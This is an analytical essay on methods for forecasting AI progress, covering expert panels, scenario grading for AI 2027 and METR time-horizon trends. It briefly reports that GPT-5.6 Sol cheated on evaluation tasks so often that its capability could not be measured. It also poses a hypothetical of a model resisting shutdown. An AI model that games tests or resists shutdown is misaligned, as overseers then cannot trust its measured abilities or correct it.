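A single tournament can't show how people respond to new evidence. In 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month (Murphy et al., 2025). The median can change between ordinary surveys just because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that questioning the same people repeatedly may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

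Few of LEAP's questions have come due, but a model has already matched one forecast for 2030. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score by any model on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

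A commenter on FRI's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had. Luck alone probably doesn't explain its score, since a model that solved 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right only about one time in twenty. But the question was about the best score by *any* model, and a lucky high score becomes more likely as more models take the test.

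The other forecast was for the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, the testing organization METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The rise from 1.5 hours was over four fifths of the increase the experts expected, with more than seven months of the year left, although such measurements become unstable for the strongest models.

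Readers can also check whether a panel's forecasts are consistent with each other, without waiting for any outcome. The experts' figure for 2026 implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and growing from 3.4 hours to eight by then implies that each doubling takes more than two years. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply, or different people may hold the median view on the two questions. Readers should want to know the reason before relying on the 2030 date.

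The same survey's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median estimate of the chance of such agreement was 80%. Combining the two medians puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

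LEAP asked its panelists in mid-2025 and again nine months later to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters had more reason to revise their views because they had underestimated AI more in the 2022 tournament. Nobody can score the new ratings until 2040.

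The latest surveys mostly ask for forecasts that depend on how fast AI develops. In FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The panel's answers therefore depend heavily on what "slow" and "rapid" mean. An earlier question about those scenarios had gone wrong.

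### The question about "rapid progress"

LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it writes prizewinning novels and develops new cures for cancer. FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". Yarrow Bouchard pointed out this mismatch between the question and the reported result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The forum writer titotal then worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

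FRI had treated three questions with different answers as if they were the same question. Suppose, following titotal's example, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. She also expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second.

| Question | Where it appeared | Her answer |
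|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report, before correction | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | Footnote, before correction | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | The survey | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35% |

The error matters more when one works backwards from the published figure. An expert with this view of the panel who answered 23% would have believed that rapid progress had less than a 5% chance if she had read the question correctly, but a 23% chance if she had misread it as asking for her own view. Nobody can tell from the data which experts misread the question. One superforecaster admitted doing so, and the question was three and a half pages long.

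By December 2, 2025, FRI had changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately but can't show what respondents meant. Ezra Karger of FRI defended asking about the panel's vote because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote can be scored. He added that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. Both points are fair, but as titotal replied, a forecaster who answers 50% may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think panelists will choose at random. The proposed remedy is to ask people directly what they believe and ask about the vote separately.

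Bouchard also raised an objection that the new wording doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher, so panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario close to their view. The options may also have shifted everyone's answers towards faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

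### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

A panel can vote in 2030 on how fast AI has developed, but nobody will be able to score a forecast of human extinction if extinction occurs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens companies and users and owes them a justification. An estimated probability of extinction can justify the restriction only if there are good grounds for the estimate.

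They argue that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe lack the support that other risk estimates have. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from many small impacts and use physics to estimate the damage from a large one. AI catastrophe has neither a class of similar cases nor a reliable theory. We can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

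That leaves the forecaster's judgement, backed by a track record. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such a different subject, and FRI's own data provide little evidence that it does. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Those views also varied widely. The median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. How the question is asked can matter even more. Bouchard cites an FRI survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events.

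Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring forecasts can't reveal who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except when it is below 1%, and then says 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

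The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck and differences in difficulty outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. Of those, only the 800 or so about events with a true chance below 1% would be needed, because the forecasters give identical answers to the rest. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but FRI had 38 resolved questions of all kinds, and even a good record on 800 other rare events might not carry over to AI. Better scoring doesn't fix this lack of comparable cases, which is the strongest part of the argument.

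The argument gives officials good reason not to cite "3%" as a measurement. But it doesn't show that the risk is small, and a government that decides to do nothing is also relying on a guess. Forecasters have therefore looked for ways to learn from distant predictions without treating them as measurements.

### Conditional trees

Building a conditional tree for a distant event takes several steps:

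1. Each forecaster gives a probability for the distant event.
2. The group lists events that will resolve within a few years and may bear on it.
3. For each of these, forecasters say how likely it is, and what probability they would give the distant event if it happened and if it did not.
4. Organizers check that these last two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, average to the answer from step 1.
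5. They keep the events that would move forecasters most and repeat the questions along each branch.

An event that everyone expects is of little use, because if someone already gives it a 90% chance, its happening can't raise their probability of anything else by more than a ninth of the earlier value. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study published by METR, experts and superforecasters considered which test results would make them expect AI research to speed up threefold. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected such scores by 2027. They thought it would be more informative if AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Assuming that happened, the experts' median probability of a threefold speedup rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters'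 to 18%.

FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave a catastrophe caused by AI a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose Ann accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and ignores moderate progress. Her overall probability of such a catastrophe is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

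Ann thinks AI systems have a 60% chance of beating researchers at month-long projects by the end of 2027 if progress is rapid, and a 10% chance if it is slow. Her overall probability for this result is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% = 22.5%. If it happens, her probability of rapid progress rises to 15 / 22.5, or 67%, and her probability of catastrophe to 0.67 × 10% + 0.33 × 2% = 7.3%. This assumes that the result changes her estimate of catastrophe only by changing her estimate of the speed of progress. Ben agrees with her about the speed of progress but considers a catastrophe twenty times less likely in either case.

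| Probability of catastrophe | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 2% | 0.1% |
| If progress is rapid | 10% | 0.5% |
| Today | 4% | 0.2% |
| After AI beats researchers at month-long projects | 7.3% | 0.37% |
| After 2027 ends without this | 3.0% | 0.15% |

The result would nearly double both probabilities, but Ann's would still be twenty times Ben's. They disagree about what powerful AI would do, so no test of how fast it is coming can settle their dispute.

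The tree can't show whether 4% was a good estimate. Organizers can score Ann's 22.5% at the end of 2027 and check whether she changes her mind as she said she would, but they can't score the 7.3%. Her figures also don't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five, because a world with rapid progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways that affect the risk.

### Adversarial collaboration

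Ann and Ben could look for a better test together. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree in advance on what evidence would count:

1. Each describes the other's position until the other accepts the description as fair.
2. They agree on definitions, so that they are not assigning probabilities to different catastrophes.
3. Each proposes near-term events that would change their own mind, and both say how far they would move under each outcome.
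4. They choose the events most likely to bring them closer, write the resolution criteria, and meet again once the events resolve.

Suppose they choose the question of whether a leading developer will find one of its models resisting shutdown and fail to correct the behavior within six months. Ann says this would raise her probability from 4% to 8%, and Ben says it would raise his from 0.2% to 4%. She would then be only twice as worried as he is. But Ben's answers are consistent only if he gives the event at most a 5% chance, since 5% of 4% already accounts for his whole 0.2%. A skeptic doesn't expect to see the evidence that would move him most, so if Ben is right, the two may wait years without their estimates getting any closer.

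Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study by FRI found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. This suggests that more benchmark results would not have resolved them. Even when an adversarial collaboration leads two opponents to agree, both may be wrong, and a different pair from the same two camps might have chosen different tests.

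### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters without waiting for the outcome, for predicting what other forecasters will say. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes how it works:

1. Organizers randomly divide forecasters into groups.
2. Everyone submits a forecast.
3. Organizers calculate each group's median.
4. They pay the members of a group more the closer its median is to that of another group.

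If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best guess at that group's median answer should be close to their own best estimate of the truth. Using medians also makes it harder for a few people to collude.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who each completed ten forecasting tasks. Some had no reward for accuracy, some earned more for being close to the real outcome, and some earned more for being close to the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. The last group was significantly more accurate than the unrewarded group. However, its members were not predicting the forecasts of people like themselves. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be nearly right, and so tried to predict the real outcome anyway. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such payment schemes and judged the evidence for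 them too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

Paying people to match others can also lead them to hide what only they know. In a simpler scheme that pays two people for giving a picture the same label, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx is better off writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. A forecaster with unusual evidence of danger from AI faces a similar temptation. If she thinks the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1%, she gains nothing by pulling her own group's median towards 10%, even if she is right. Medians reduce this problem only if enough people in both groups have the same evidence.

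Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method can work for AI catastrophe. It assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Effort may not help if there is little evidence to find. FRI has also already published medians from its 2022 tournament, which paid people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, so a participant in the next tournament could copy those figures and expect to do well. Organizers could ask her for both her own probability and her prediction of the other group's, as titotal proposed for LEAP. A large gap between the two would show that her prediction didn't reflect her own view. But since her pay would depend only on the prediction, organizers would have to trust her to report her own probability honestly.

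## Grading scenarios and trend forecasts, 2025 and 2026

Readers can start checking a scenario within months because it describes the coming years in order, with dates, while panels that forecast distant events may wait years for their first useful result. The best-known AI scenario is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading AI company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

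A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance of all twenty being right would be about 1%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he still thinks it valuable to work through specific ones, even if each is unlikely. A grader therefore learns more from checking whether events are following the scenario's path, and how fast, than from checking whether the whole story came true.

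### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the story with what happened in its first nine months. (Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of AI 2027.) For the numerical predictions they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier. It is 1 if a quantity is changing as fast as in the story, 2 if it is changing twice as fast, and 0.5 if half as fast. For a level that both the story and the world have reached, one can calculate it as

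pace multiplier = time the story took to reach the level ÷ time it really took

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. Counting from April 1 to June 30 and to October 1 gives 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, so a few weeks can change the ratio a lot over such a short period. AI 2027's own figure was 0.44, according to a comment by Lifland on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

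If the world hasn't reached the predicted level, the grader finds when the scenario reached the world's actual level. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. Assuming a steady rise over three months, the scenario reached 74.5% after about two and a half weeks, so actual progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, exceeding the predicted $18 billion.

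Other forecasters made the same kinds of mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A disappointing benchmark score need not change everyone's predicted date for human-level AI by the same amount. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people may expect human-level AI late because they expect scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores mean little.

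### One number from fifteen

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the multipliers within each category of prediction, and then across categories. Depending on the type of average, the results ranged from 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which the two summarized as roughly 65%. Weighting all predictions equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap comes from compute, the processing power available for AI. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 100% and all 15 averaged 75%, the other eight would average about 53%. The authors did not want compute to dominate because they are much less sure how capable a given amount of compute will make an AI, and they can measure capability separately. That is sensible, but someone who thinks compute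 drives everything else could reasonably weight it more.

The choice matters because the authors use the pace to correct the story's dates. The story allows 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 and 33 months to the end of that year. Dividing these by each pace gives the following dates.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
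| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The second row matches the authors' own calculation of late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expect companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

In July 2026 they added that newer data put the pace at about 75%, though the analysis was preliminary. This figure matches the 75% mean from February only by coincidence. Multipliers can change quickly. A few months after grading valuation at 0.44, Lifland wrote that valuations were close to the $1 trillion in the story for April 2026, so the multiplier had risen to about 1. A company's official valuation jumps when investors agree on a new price, so a grader who measures just before a jump will get a much lower figure than one who measures just after.

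Even an accurate measure of the pace of progress in 2025 can't test the most dramatic part of AI 2027. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario combines two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that, and that the first doesn't imply the second. The objection is right, and correcting the scenario's dates by a constant factor assumes the leap will happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone will be able to say with much confidence, even at the end of 2026, whether the leap will begin in 2027.

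### Grading one's own story

Kurzweil's generous marks for himself are a reason to be wary of authors who grade their own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem to have been stricter. They published their spreadsheet and preferred the weighting that made events look furthest behind the scenario. A slow pace also reflected less badly on them. titotal (2025) noted in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that none of the scenario's authors gave 2027 as a median date, so they should have expected events to lag somewhat.

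Their judgement matters most for "AI software R&D uplift", which is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and put it at only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. Nobody observes uplift directly, so the authors had to compare one of their own estimates with another. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. The AI Futures Project says it then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

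Kokotajlo replied to Second Thoughts that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. Lifland instead wrote that the pace was 17% *slower* than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83 instead of 0.17. Separate grades for the starting level and the growth since then would have been easier for readers to follow.

What was predicted can also be unclear. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model in which AI takes over coding in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. A strict grader should use 0.66, because readers saw the published curve, but 1.04 better indicates how good the model was.

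For the rest of the story, the authors quoted passages and commented on them. They concluded that most of these predictions were "on pace", but gave no count and used no fixed scale. Some marks are lenient. They accepted a passage about coding agents that take instructions through the workplace apps Slack and Teams as correct in spirit, although they didn't think many people used agents that way. They marked other passages down. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead, but they found a lead of two months at most. They also admitted that a passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it.

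The hardest prediction to grade was that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to AI 2027 had excluded anything that users deliberately provoked, but users had only partly provoked Grok's behavior, and the authors left the verdict open. The footnote did help, because without it they could have invented the exclusion afterwards.

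An outside check gave a somewhat better result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from the autumn of 2025, put events about one month behind the story after roughly six months. That is a pace of 83%, though rounding to whole months makes the figure very imprecise. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026), also by an outsider, graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, the grader considered three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Lifland and Kokotajlo could usefully do the same for their qualitative predictions.

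### The scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. It covered 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander, who wrote the prose of AI 2027, said in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen.

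*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is a more systematic attempt by an outsider, who found 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The grader's own totals for the last two columns were each one too low.) Just over half the predictions were fully right, and the share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Every prediction marked wrong scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo's errors were among the more speculative predictions.

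The grader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. The difficulty ratings are open to hindsight bias. The grader compares Kokotajlo's average for correctness, 1.43 out of 2, with 0.82 for Isaac Asimov, but warns that Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The counts in the table give Kokotajlo a slightly lower average of 1.34.

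Kokotajlo reviewed his scenario with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted that companies would make models work for longer before answering and link them into teams, which he called "bureaucracies". He thought he had overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories, but said his predictions had too few numbers to show how wrong he was. He thought he had probably been wrong about propaganda too, but couldn't rule out that it was as widespread as he had predicted and nobody had noticed. The propaganda prediction needed better resolution criteria, since even he couldn't grade it after five years.

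The record is still impressive for a forecast written in 2021, and is a reason to take Kokotajlo's next scenario seriously. But he says he was lucky to get some of the exact years right. People also went back to his scenario partly because it had turned out well, and they have less reason to revisit scenarios that didn't.

### Testing the model behind a date

Readers can test the calculations behind AI 2027's date without waiting for 2027. Its published model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they reach a chosen length. One forecaster set this length at 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland set it at ten years.

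The authors gave 40 to 45% of the probability to a "superexponential" curve. It starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double. Each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third 3.6. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the 10% reduction, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

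The doubling times add up to T₀/α, or 45 months. By then the horizon has doubled infinitely many times, so it is infinite whatever its starting value.

Changing the inputs exposes this behavior. With the original settings, and leaving out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve reaches ten years of work after about 37 months. If it starts at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times lower, it gets there after about 45 months. On an ordinary exponential curve with the same first doubling time, the lower start would add a delay of over 13 years. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the single most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecast therefore depends much more on the shape of the curve than on how capable AI is today.

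But the curve is very sensitive to α. At 5% the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30 months. Every simulation used an α of 10%, so the published range of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. (Lifland's later version lets α vary.) Armstrong's counterfactual resiliency test checks whether a pattern holds when history is changed, and a tester can run a similar check here just by changing a line of code.

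Another test is to run the model backwards and compare it with the past. titotal found that, in the model, help from AI made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the model's own forecasters had put the effect at 3 to 30%. The curves also matched METR's earlier measurements poorly. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project blamed much of this on a bug. Fixing it made the superexponential curve fit better and the exponential one fit worse. The group admitted that the improvement was luck, because it hadn't checked the model against the past before publishing it.

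A good fit to past data wouldn't show which forecast is right either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points then available, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust.

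| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings speed up by 20% each time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress stalls | Never | Never |

Later measurements can eliminate some of these curves. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours, and the 80% horizon METR gave for the Mythos preview in May 2026 was about three hours, so the first two curves have failed. Going from 15 minutes to three hours in a little over a year means doubling about every four months. That is close to the "new normal" and much faster than the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. This pace doesn't rule out a later stall.

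The authors said they liked this part of the critique and agreed with it, but they still defended the superexponential curve and would now give it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. They also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year ones takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. titotal had replied to earlier versions of these arguments that an amateur can get through a week's work by copying from tutorials, but year-long projects need real experience. titotal added that AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Even if growth must eventually speed up, that doesn't show when the speed-up starts or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

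A tester should also check that the calculation uses the published data. The forecasters' preferred method seemed to start from a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code took the date when AI would master that benchmark directly from their own estimates. Lifland said the curve had "informed" those estimates.

Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, had found problems in the forecast, and the forecasters had found a few more themselves. Fixing these moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. In his first reply, Lifland had said that the critique did not overturn the conclusion that this was "a serious possibility". Wark's analysts took that phrase to mean anything from 25% to 95%, a range that includes both the original and corrected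 probabilities.

titotal thinks people should not make major decisions on the basis of models like this. The authors answer that the alternative is intuition alone, and that someone deciding whether to go to law school is making a guess about AI whether or not they write down a number. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar line, although its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. A flawed model can indeed be better than none if readers know how far its answer moves when someone changes the assumptions. The first readers of AI 2027 didn't know that.

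### When the instrument decides the result

All these curves depend on METR's measurements, which have become harder to make. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on the tasks, so the result depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating (METR, 2026).

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
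| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

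None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats may also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its longest tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR said none of the numbers was a robust measurement. Whether a forecast of a 50-hour horizon by mid-2026 counts as correct would depend on the rule.

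The software around a model can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. A program called a harness connects the model to the test. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one built by its developer. The first score is better for comparing companies' models, because they all use the same harness. The second may better reflect what a customer with the developer's full product can do. In this case, the question "Will a model score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" has no clear answer unless it specifies which harness counts.

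### How much public evidence is there?

The single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public data that trend forecasts rely on. Costa had meant to use the data to forecast AI milestones but found too few usable connections between the records. Of the 62 systems he had collected, released up to August 12, 2026, 43 had a training compute estimate and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Companies with closed models had mostly stopped disclosing compute, and METR's horizons in the sample covered only closed models.

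This bears directly on AI 2027, whose greatest stated uncertainty is how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI. Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, better data or more effort at the time of the test.

Costa also counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon program. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in the tasks could affect all of them, and they can't confirm one another as separate studies would. The 73% probably overstates METR's share. Fifty-two is twice 26, so Costa seems to have counted each system's 50% and 80% horizons separately. Counting each system once would give 26 results out of 45, or 58%.

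Changes to the test also complicate trend forecasts. Costa compared results for seven systems that took both the old and new versions of METR's task suite and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale. This means that when one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted for this difference, but a forecaster who joined the two series without doing so could mistake part of it for faster progress. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the distortion could be tiny or large, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope of 1.1 would take about 31 systems.

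Costa chose the 62 systems because they were prominent or had the records he needed, and he lists four that he knows he left out. A forecaster using these public records has only seven systems that link compute to time horizons. Because of how Costa chose the sample, it can't show what share of all AI systems has such data or how much of all AI testing METR does. It also doesn't cover the companies' private records, which may be much fuller.

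His practical advice doesn't depend on the sample. He wants every dated forecast to name the version of the benchmark, the exact model, the tools and computing budget it may use, and who or what does the scoring. He also wants forecasters to say how they will link old results to new ones if the test changes, and to decide in advance how they will check the forecast against past data. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that forecasts about time horizons also need a rule for attempts in which the model cheats.

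## Using language models to extract and settle predictions

Grading predictions by hand is slow, as Arb Research found when it searched the work of three novelists. Since 2025 several people have tried using language models instead, which can read a book in minutes. The models make mistakes too, and researchers have measured only some of these mistakes.

### The steps

The published systems each do part of the job. Combined, and with a few safeguards added, they suggest this procedure:

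1. Find the forward-looking statements in a text.
2. Restate each one as a declarative sentence with a date, and keep the original wording next to it.
3. Discard any statement that a third party could not decide.
4. Remove duplicates, so that a claim the author repeats doesn't count several times.
5. Gather evidence, and record where each item came from and when.
6. Have several models settle the claim separately.
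7. Send the cases on which they disagree to a person, along with a random sample of those on which they agree.

### Two prompts and a small test

The outsider who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario by hand also had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempt the task, and published the prompts under the user name jonnyspicer. Under the first prompt, the model should restate each forecast about AI as a clear declarative sentence and add the year in which someone could check it. For example, "in 10 years" in a text from 2021 becomes 2031. If the text gives no time, the model should use its "best judgment".

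jonnyspicer then uses a second prompt to have the model search the same text for predictions it missed. The model must look for implicit predictions in descriptions of the present, conditional ones ("if X happens, then Y will follow"), claims about which of two events will come first, and negative ones ("X won't happen until..."). It must skip opinions about what ought to happen and anything as vague as "AI will continue to improve".

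These rules are sensible, but parts of the prompts conflict with them. One example of a valid prediction, that existing methods won't be enough for full self-driving without far more data, has no date. The model must also check that its confidence level matches the text, but its answer can contain only a sentence and a year, and the first prompt lists an added confidence figure as an error. An author's "probably" is therefore lost, so nobody can infer a probability from it later.

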